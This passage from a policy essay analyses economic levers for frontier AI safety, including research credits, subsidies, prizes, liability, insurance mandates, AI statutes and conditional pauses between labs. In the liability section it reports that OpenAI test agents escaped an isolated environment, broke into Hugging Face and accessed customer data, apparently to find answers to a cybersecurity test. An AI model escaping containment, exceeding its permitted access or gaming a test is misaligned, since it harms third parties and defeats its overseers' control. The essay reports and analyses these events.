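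A credit can also pay for research that a company would have done anyway. To prevent this, Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to spend more on qualifying research than they did the year before. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the plan with a hypothetical company that spends $40 million and earns a credit of $10 million. If it had spent $39 million the year before, the government would be paying $10 million for $1 million of extra research. A company could also alternate between spending $20 million and $60 million and qualify every second year, without spending more overall than it would at a steady $40 million. A lab whose whole budget doubles will usually pass the test without giving safety higher priority. A credit for raising safety's share of the research budget would be harder to earn through growth alone.

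The details of a tax credit can change its value several times over. Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which the company pays no tax. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, that saves the company $2.1 million, which is about 5% of the research cost instead of 25%.

A company with no taxable profit gets nothing from a research credit at first. American law lets it save the unused credit for up to 20 years, but the credit loses value with the wait. A $10 million credit that a lab expects to use in ten years is worth about $6 million today at a 5% discount rate, and $2.1 million with the yearly weight of 0.855 used earlier. Haykel suggests letting loss-making companies take the credit as cash or sell it. This would solve the problem, though cash also attracts false claims. Britain, which pays some of its research relief in cash, estimated that error and fraud accounted for 17.6%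 of all its research relief in 2021–22.

Capability research already gets tax relief. Axios (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was lobbying to put its credit into that year's budget bill. According to BioWorld, the law President Trump signed in July restored the full deduction for research costs in general, which makes both capability and safety work cheaper. OpenAI wants the ordinary research credit to treat computing differently, and Leahey supports this request in *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*. If more of the computing used for capability work qualifies, a safety credit will have to be larger to change how a lab divides its budget.

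### The government as a customer

Arbel calls the wider approach "catalytic regulation", meaning incentives that reward safety without restricting anyone. Besides tax credits, he proposes giving labs with a good safety record priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. He argues that such measures are cheap and politically realistic, and that the methods and standards they produce would make later regulation easier to write.

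A contract has some advantages over a tax credit. It is worth as much to a loss-making lab as to a profitable one. The agency can also demand test results before it pays, and cancel the contract if the lab later drops its precautions. But the sums are small for a frontier lab. Even if all $200 million of OpenAI's Pentagon deal were profit, it would cover less than a sixth of the example lab's loss.

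Arbel cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that government purchasing matters to the biggest labs. Purchasing does matter to them, but in that dispute the government used it to punish restraint. An agency buys what helps it do its job, and a precaution that limits the product may count against the seller. Giving safe labs priority for government contracts would therefore require criteria that the purchasing agency doesn't control.

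Arbel also wants to use prestige to reward safety, including through a presidential medal for safety research and a public leaderboard. He claims that labs can't reliably fake the achievements these would recognise, but the record of safety benchmarks gives reason to doubt this for the leaderboard. His evidence from other awards is also hard to interpret. Employers in a US government scheme that recognises workplace safety have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but they need a below-average rate to join.

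### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Governments and cloud companies can also subsidise computing, which labs use for both safety and capability. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a lab buys computing and divides it between the two. Its performance is

p = B × (computing for performance)^β

and the odds that it avoids a disaster are

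s = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how quickly more computing improves safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system gets more capable.

If cheaper computing leads a lab to double both amounts, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). For a lab with a 10% chance of disaster and α and β both equal to 0.5, doubling lowers that chance to 8.5% if θ is 0.5 and raises it to 11.7% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when the competitors are identical, more expensive computing makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α/β. So a tax on computing helps if danger outgrows safety research as systems improve; otherwise, a subsidy does. There is no good estimate of θ for frontier models.

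The effect of a subsidy also depends on who gets it. A big enough subsidy to one lab makes disaster very unlikely in the model, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing the race. Smaller subsidies can backfire. If θ is fairly high, helping the weaker lab narrows the gap and makes both labs less careful, so helping the leader is safer. If θ is higher still, the safest policy in the paper's example is to subsidise nobody.

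In the model, helping the more careful lab often makes things worse unless that lab is much more careful than its rival. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post on the same equations, suggests that this happens because the rival takes more risks to keep up when the careful lab gets cheaper computing. The careful lab's extra safety may not make up for those risks. The difference between Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C on the Future of Life Institute's index is unlikely to be large enough. These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, so Jensen and colleagues may have missed exceptions.

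Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about the whole industry. In their model, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), suggests combining policies that "limit the number of competitors and then offer support". This would give a few companies both public money and protection from new rivals, so the government would need a way to make sure they spent the money on safety.

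### A cautious public competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government could improve matters in some conditions by entering the race itself with a project that puts safety ahead of speed. If the public project succeeds first, the result is more likely to be safe. Its presence can also make private companies more cautious. In the model, a company that convincingly commits to going slowly has the same effect on its rivals, who face less pressure and slow down too.

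Other labs may respond only modestly to a public project. In Gan's model, when one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if a common rule held all three labs to the same slow pace. Gan's case is more favourable than a public project in one respect, because an existing lab slows down, while a public project adds another competitor.

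A public project would influence its competitors only if they thought it might win. Building a credible rival to companies with computing bills like Anthropic's would be enormously expensive. Switzerland is advancing a similar approach, according to UChicago Harris, but Apertus, the language model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, has at most 70 billion parameters and was never a contender for AGI. A government that did spend enough to compete might also become less cautious, particularly if it saw the project as part of a contest with another country. The project would need legal limits on its speed that a new government couldn't easily remove.

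### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess which researchers or methods will work, but it does have to define success in advance. For example, a government could offer $100 million for a method that finds hidden backdoors in large models. The rules might require the method to catch 90% of the backdoors the judges had secretly planted, with false alarms on no more than 1% of clean models. Nobody could write an equally clear test for "a method that makes superhuman AI trustworthy". Even the backdoor test might reward a method that finds planted faults but misses those that arise on their own.

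Several organisations have tried prizes in AI, mostly with small sums:

- In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, asked for ways to get an AI to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better. It judged proposals by trying to think of cases in which they would fail. From 197 entries it gave 32 prizes and some honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. These paid for promising ideas, not a solution.
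- The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. The judges gave eleven third prizes of $5,000 and decided that no entry deserved a first or second prize.
- The Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks in a competition that ended in 2025.
- DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a much larger contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The winning team received $4 million in 2025. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, which gave them a clear way to keep score. The contest was about using AI for security, though, and did not test whether the AI itself was safe.

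Like small grants, prizes of this size won't persuade a frontier lab to delay a release. Entrants also bear the risk of failure. A team with a 10% chance of winning and costs of $5 million needs a prize of more than $50 million to expect a profit, and it needs the $5 million up front. Funders can help by paying for intermediate steps or by combining a prize with grants.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if someone makes it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The buyer has to specify the product, price and quantity, and appoint someone independent to decide whether a product qualifies.

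This arrangement suits things that people need to buy repeatedly. A group of governments could promise to buy 1,000 safety inspections of AI models at $1 million each from any company whose inspectors found enough planted faults. That would give testing companies a reason to invest in better tools, and $1 billion of income that didn't come from the labs. A single large prize, paid only if the winner publishes, would work better for a new training method, because every lab can copy a published method for almost nothing. Arbel suggests letting the inventor patent the method and charge rivals a modest fee, but each fee would add a little to the safety tax.

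Governments and charities are the natural funders, because everyone benefits from a published method. Labs could contribute through a joint levy, which would cost each the same share and leave none at a disadvantage. The funders could make a promise believable for ten years by putting the money in a trust from which a later government can't withdraw it. The specification can still go out of date. Smaller prizes every year or two, with new tests each time, would be a weaker incentive than a single large one but could keep up with the technology.

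Paying for better safety research methods could achieve more than paying labs to do more safety work. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research while labs still devote 5% of their computing to it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 44%. Raising that share to 25% instead lowers the chance only to 53.6%. Labs react to the better methods by putting 95% of their computing into capability research, the most the model allows. If they stayed at 50%, the chance would fall to 31.6%.

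## Can liability, insurance and regulation make unsafe development cost more?

Labs in Gan's model use better safety methods to race harder, because they still lose little by taking risks. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, could change that. A lab that had to pay for all the harm it caused would gain from every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, and the government wouldn't need to know which precautions those were.

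Even perfect liability would leave labs competing for the first-mover prize. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is still 33% when each racing lab takes into account all the danger it adds. Courts make companies pay for much less than the full danger they create.

### Where liability fails

A company's expected loss in court from a possible disaster is

p × q × min(H, W)

where p is the chance of the disaster, q is the chance that the victims win, H is the harm and W is everything the company has. The last term is the smaller of H and W.

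A firm worth $10 billion with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm creates $10 billion of expected harm. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it couldn't pay the full damages. It can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is at most $100 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. Halving the risk would be worth $5 billion to the world but only $50 million to the firm, so the firm would refuse to spend $60 million on it.

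Victims also have to prove what caused the harm. If a criminal used a chatbot's advice to make a weapon, the victims would have to show which model gave the advice and that it made a difference. The firm could answer that the criminal would have found the information elsewhere, or that the criminal alone was responsible. If the victims have a 20% chance of winning, the firm's expected loss falls to $20 million.

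In most American accident cases, victims must also prove negligence, meaning that the company took less than reasonable care. Courts mostly judge this by comparing the company with best practice in its industry (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). If every lab in a race cuts testing short, a court may therefore accept short testing as reasonable care. Strict liability removes this defence, because a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

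Lawsuits are also slow. If a lab expects to pay $1 billion in damages eight years after skipping a test, it counts that as about $290 million today, using the earlier yearly weight of 0.855.

After the worst disasters, there might be no working courts or nobody left to compensate. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that courts award extra, punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the firm's carelessness also creates a 20% chance of a lesser accident. If a court could take all of the firm's $10 billion after that accident, the firm's expected loss would be $2 billion instead of $100 million. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victims' actual losses. If those losses were $10 million, punitive damages would usually stay below $100 million.

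### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over a recent near miss will test some of these limits. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

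California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges, among other things, that the company misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

In the other part, California alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

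OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. It also cited its stronger safeguards and the technical reports it has published since the incident. The first argument would help OpenAI somewhat if the court judged negligence by what competitors do, but much less if the court accepts that the danger to the public is itself a nuisance.

The fixed penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, so 80 violations would cost $400,000. A court could count far more violations, for example one for each time the company misled someone. California courts ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million for misleading marketing of surgical implants, under the same law and a related one. It would take 260,000 violations for the penalties to match the $1.3 billion that the lab in the first example loses by testing.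 A court order that restricts how OpenAI trains and tests its agents could cost the company more than the penalties.

The nuisance claim matters most for catastrophic risk, because it lets the state act even when an incident has done little direct damage. The deception claim is a weaker incentive for safety, because a lab can protect itself either by being more honest, which is useful, or by promising less.

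Other suits concern harm to identifiable people, where liability works better. Florida sued OpenAI in June over alleged dangers to children and ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the ten counts.

### What an insurer adds

Insurance could make a company pay for danger before anything goes wrong. Trout's December 2025 article makes the most detailed case for using it this way with frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI systems and would gain from a larger market. He says in a later summary, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

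Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer wants to avoid paying, so it may inspect the company, charge more for risky conduct, make the company pay part of each loss, or refuse coverage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Invented figures for the $10 billion firm show how much depends on the premium. The insurer covers the first $2 billion of any claim, and the table gives the yearly gain from halving each risk, in millions of dollars:

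| | 4% chance of a $1 billion accident | 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, no insurance | 20 | 50 |
| Firm, premium stays the same | 0 | 50 |
| Firm, premium falls with the risk | 20 | 60 |
| Everyone together | 20 | 5,000 |

With a fixed premium, the firm gains nothing from preventing the smaller accident. An accurate premium restores that incentive. But the firm would lose its $10 billion in the disaster with or without insurance, so even an accurate premium adds only $10 million to its incentive to prevent it.

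Trout also concludes, to his surprise, that covering damages the labs can't pay is not the main benefit of insurance. He estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which is small next to the assets of Google or Microsoft. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion bill might bankrupt several start-ups. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion and is now worth about $1 trillion, so his conclusion applies to it as well.

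Trout sees more potential in using insurance to correct other problems. Labs hurry to win customers and underinvest in safety research that would also help their rivals. A serious accident at one lab would damage the reputation of all of them. Founders also tend to be overconfident. An insurer that covers all the labs would benefit from research that makes any of them safer, and it would have less reason to share the founders' optimism.

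Trout expects the effect to be strongest for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. Customers can already punish a company whose product harms them, but outsiders can't, and managers tend to ignore dangers they have never experienced. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers give more attention to large policies, especially those above about $100 million. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent leaks sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the damage.

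One of Trout's examples of a catastrophic accident is a model escaping during testing and committing several major cybercrimes. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents did something similar on a smaller scale. No customer was using those agents, so competition for customers gave OpenAI little reason to contain them.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout doesn't expect labs to buy this kind of insurance voluntarily, so he proposes requiring it. He warns against a broad mandate that makes many companies buy about $100 million of cover and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Under that mandate, insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risks from claims. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that cover only their parent company and have little reason to be strict with it.

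His alternative has three parts:

- Only a few developers at the frontier have to buy insurance, and only for catastrophic risks that the law names.
- Each needs at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for weapons of mass destruction or the failure of critical infrastructure.
- Captives don't count, and the insurer must have a strong credit rating.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such policies. Trout would therefore encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, as operators of nuclear plants have done. If they didn't, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. A mutual could borrow engineers from the labs, and its members would share the savings from fewer accidents.

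Premiums alone would give labs little financial reason to be safer. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or at most 0.25% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Paying the lowest rate instead of the highest would save a lab $80 million a year, far less than the $1.3 billion that three months of testing costs the lab in the first example.

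The insurer's power would come from being able to refuse cover. If a lab can't legally operate without cover, and only one insurer offers it, that insurer can insist on the tests, much as a licensing authority would. It therefore matters who controls the insurer. In a mutual with five equal members, each would lose $400 million if one of them caused a disaster. That gives them a reason to check on one another, but they might all save more by agreeing on easy rules.

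Trout adds that a monopoly insurer may prefer low standards if courts judge negligence by industry practice, because better practice at one lab would make the others look careless. Strict liability would remove that motive.

In September Trout returned to the idea with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, two of AIUC's founders, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Lawfare, 2026). The three propose a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and that most cases end in settlements negotiated by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

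Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage. If a firm worth $10 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster, its rivals would owe the remaining $990 billion. The firm would lose no more than before, but its rivals would have a strong reason to monitor it. The proposal's supporters, in a summary for the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), expect labs to form mutual insurers, as many big American law firms have, or to share safety technology.

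Shared liability seems unfair to a careful lab, which could go bankrupt because of a careless one. It would also work only if labs had a legal right to inspect their rivals and stop dangerous work, because otherwise they would be paying for a danger they couldn't control.

### Why insurers are pulling out

Most insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. Regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage involving AI, according to Allen's (2026) paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the companies that asked (PYMNTS, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). Insurers can also use new standard exclusions from the Insurance Services Office, whose forms underlie about 82% of American property and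 casualty policies.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, which now have to bear more of their own losses. That could make them choose safer products, but it also means no insurer is checking how they use AI or passing on lessons from claims. Allen worries mainly that businesses will adopt AI more slowly and suggests ways for the government to support an insurance market.

Insurers help only if they understand what they are insuring. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Their guarantees made the investments look safer and attracted more buyers.

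The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical that insurers regulate companies well. In a 2022 article they argued that insurers often fail to limit moral hazard, sometimes underprice policies to win customers, and in some cases help policyholders avoid liability through box-ticking. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor, which can offer a lower price because the risk has fallen.

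In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied lessons from cybersecurity insurance to AI. They argued that insurers would struggle to tell which AI companies were safer and would base prices on crude measures such as a company's size and industry. A lab would then pay nearly the same premium even if it tested its models more carefully.

Trout accepts that pricing will be difficult, but replies that a government agency would struggle too, and that insurers can make cover depend on specific precautions. Cybersecurity insurers, for example, often require customers to use more than a password to log in. Crude prices could also discourage dangerous activity in general, even if they don't reward care.

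The sceptics seem right that insurers can't price catastrophic risk accurately, since nobody has the data to tell a 0.5% yearly risk from a 0.1% one. Setting conditions for coverage is more promising, because an inspector can check whether a lab isolates its test agents without knowing how likely a disaster is. But this only works for dangers the inspector has thought of. In Trout's case studies, insurers coped fairly well with rare events they had considered, such as the effect of a pandemic on life insurance, but suffered ruinous losses from events they had overlooked, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

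The government could require insurers to estimate the cost of AI disasters before one happens. American insurers already have to do this for hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Investors could provide another estimate if labs issued catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests. These bonds pay a high return, but investors can lose their entire investment if a disaster happens. A safer lab could pay a lower return if investors had some way of knowing it was safer.

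### What the statutes require

A government can fine a lab for skipping a precaution without waiting for harm or for an insurer to act. The table shows the main laws in early December 2026 and one federal bill, with each maximum fine as a share of Anthropic's $81 billion annualised revenue.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Enforcement so far | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information, no known fines | Up to 3% |
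| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | No known fines | 0.001% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 | 0.004% |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Would create a federal AI Safety Board | $250,000 per violation per day | Not law | 0.1% for a year-long violation |

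A $1 million fine equals about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The lab in the first example would have to pay 1,300 such fines to lose what it gains by releasing early. A lab that follows SB 53 or the RAISE Act therefore probably does so for other reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity or a wider investigation. A violation could also help victims prove negligence in a later lawsuit.

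Companies published safety frameworks before recent legal deadlines, which suggests that small fines can still get them to publish documents. But SB 53 lets each lab write the framework it must follow, so a lab that stops testing after two months can break the law if it promised three months, but not if it promised three days.

California's suit shows that older laws can matter more than new ones aimed at AI. According to Xinhua, the case relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which allow a court to take profits and order changes. SB 53 may help future cases by requiring labs to report incidents that prosecutors would otherwise have to discover.

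Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the federal bill in September, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Its penalty would grow with each day of a violation, but a year-long violation would still cost only about $91 million. A Michigan bill introduced in 2025 would require a yearly outside audit, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The audit would address a weakness of the other two state laws, which rely heavily on labs' own reports.

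### Europe's larger threat

The EU's maximum fine is much bigger, at 3% of turnover in the previous financial year, but that is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August. For a company that grew that much, the maximum fine would be less than 1% of current revenue, or under four days of sales.

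The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, a year after the rules began to apply. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, says the office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that evaluations can take place before release. If a lab earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe, a three-month ban there would cost about 6% of a year's revenue, twice the maximum fine.

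Enforcement has begun with formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received requests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected Europe and what the companies had changed since.

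The office may not be able to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter described by Uuk calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify labs' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on the labs' own declarations. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help.

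### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule can also make AI less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a lab that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, that adapts it for customers:

1. The government sets a minimum level of safety for the lab, the finished product or both.
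2. The lab invests in performance and safety.
3. The specialist adds to both.
4. They sell the product and share the revenue.

In the basic case, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. A company's safety work costs the square of the amount it contributes. Performance works in the same way and is unaffected by the rules below. The formulas give these results:

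| Minimum safety level | Lab adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 for the finished product | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 for the lab, 1.0 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

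Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Setting a minimum of 0.4 reduces its safety by a fifth, because the lab now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever happens. The lab stops spending on safety, which saves it more than it loses in revenue, and the specialist does just enough to comply. In this case, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum on the finished product backfires whenever costs follow this general pattern and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. Letting the two companies negotiate how to share revenue did not prevent this in their numerical tests. A rule that applies only to the lab never backfires in the model.

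A rule that binds both companies can make them safer and richer, as the last row shows. Each would benefit if both did more safety work, but neither can trust the other to do it. The lab knows that the specialist will cut back at the last moment, so it doesn't invest more either. If a rule requires the work from both, each can rely on the other to do it.

Tsoy's model does not produce this result, because its travel agencies make up for any safety data the AI provider leaves out, even without a rule. A minimum below the level the agencies aim for therefore gives the provider no new chance to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the lab has done, so only a rule can make the specialist compensate for a lab that does less. Tsoy also studies fines for accidents, which reward every extra improvement, whereas companies can stop improving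 once they meet a minimum.

A specialist can't always replace the lab's work. A hospital can check whether a chatbot gives good medical advice, but it can't test whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. A rule that left such tests to hospitals would either fail or drive hospitals away from AI. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the government can measure safety and punish every violation, which makes their strong rules look easier to enforce than they would be.

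The EU's timetable happens to reduce the risk of backfiring, because labs face duties before many of the specialists do. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are already in force, while Gao reports that it has postponed most rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 or August 2028.

### Do rules protect the biggest labs?

Complying with a rule often costs a small company almost as much as a large one. If documents, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.02% of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 20%. Large labs may therefore support rules that hurt their smaller competitors. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

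Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the EU's strictest duties apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Trout would limit his insurance mandate to a few frontier developers, and suggests letting any smaller ones it covers buy less insurance.

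A market with fewer labs might also be safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more firms makes catastrophe more likely. But the surviving labs could charge more and would have more political power, which they could use to weaken the rules. A mutual owned by the leading labs could keep out a new competitor directly by refusing to insure it. The government would need to guarantee fair access to insurance and hear appeals.

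Exempting small companies is also risky, because they have the least to lose in a catastrophe. If a start-up can build a dangerous model cheaply or adapt someone else's released model, a threshold based on revenue or computing power will miss it. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover the start-up, but somebody would have to test the model first. Governments could pay for those tests, so that a small company would face the same safety standard as Anthropic at a lower cost.

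## Can rivals reward one another for restraint?

Each lab could promise to slow down if its rivals do the same. Labs don't have to wait for a government to bind them all before doing this. A conditional promise is more useful than an unconditional one because it gives rivals a reason to slow down too.

The lab in the first example loses $1.3 billion if it alone tests for three months. Suppose it has one equal rival, whose untested model could cause the same kind of disaster. If both test, neither loses its chance at the prize. Each also gains $0.2 billion because the other's model is less likely to ruin it. The table shows the result for one lab, in billions of dollars, compared with neither lab testing:

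| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Lab releases now | +1.2 | 0 |

If the lab promises to test whatever its rival does, the rival can release early and gain $1.2 billion. If the lab promises to test only as long as its rival does, the rival can no longer count on that gain. It has to choose between losing $100 million if both test and gaining nothing if neither does. A reward of just over $100 million for each lab would then be enough to make both test. But each lab must be able to see that the other is testing, because a surprise release still brings in $1.2 billion.

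### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, even an unconditional promise can help. If one company convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down as well, and UChicago Harris reports that this can leave every company better off. Gan calculates how much one lab could achieve in a three-lab race with a 75% chance of catastrophe:

| Restrained lab's computing for capability research | Rivals' response (from 50%) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a common rule held all three labs to the same level |
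|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves only 27% to 30% of what the common rule would, and most of that comes from the restrained lab's own change. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe in the bottom row would still have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had not reacted, so their reaction accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point drop.

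The rivals react so little because they are still racing each other. With the slow lab almost out of the contest, each of the other two has about a one-in-two chance of winning the prize, up from one in three. Either would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the danger by at least about 7.5%, slightly less than the 8.3% required before.

A smaller act of restraint may have no effect on rivals, or even make them speed up. When one lab slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win. That gives the rival more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution, but it also makes the contest closer, so a month's lead matters more. Gan finds that rivals respond with more caution only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize has to be worth more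 than 3 times what each lab keeps, and with four, more than 8 times. In Gan's main case, it is worth exactly 3 times as much, which is the threshold for three labs.

In both models, a large, believable commitment slows rivals down. The models differ mainly in how the restrained company uses the resources this frees. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it spends more on making its own AI safer. In Gan's model, safety research stays at 5% of computing, and the restrained lab uses the rest to serve customers. Each lab in Gan's model also adds its own danger, so the two that keep racing still add to the total.

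In Gan's model, a joint promise to go slowly would not hold by itself either. Once every lab had slowed to the agreed pace, each would gain by speeding up again, and a lab that did so secretly would improve its odds of winning the prize.

### If labs published everything

Labs in Gan's model keep to the common pace without any rule if each immediately publishes all its capability findings, partly because none can then get ahead. Sharing also removes the other reason to hurry, which is that a lab doing extra research normally gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the danger it adds. When all three labs share their findings, the extra work speeds up the whole group, so the lab gets only a third of that benefit along with its third of the danger.

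In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the incentive to hurry. With the settings in Gan's model, a six-month delay would multiply the publisher's odds of beating each rival by about 1.6. Releasing a model for anyone to download doesn't meet the condition either, since the developer can keep its training methods secret. Gan's model also leaves out the foreign rivals who would get the findings, the revenue a lab would lose by giving the findings away, and the harm criminals could do with them.

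### What labs promised about pausing

The early pledges mostly didn't depend on what rivals did. In September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI's December 2023 framework ruled out further development of any model that remained a critical risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta later published frameworks that also described when they would stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these four, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

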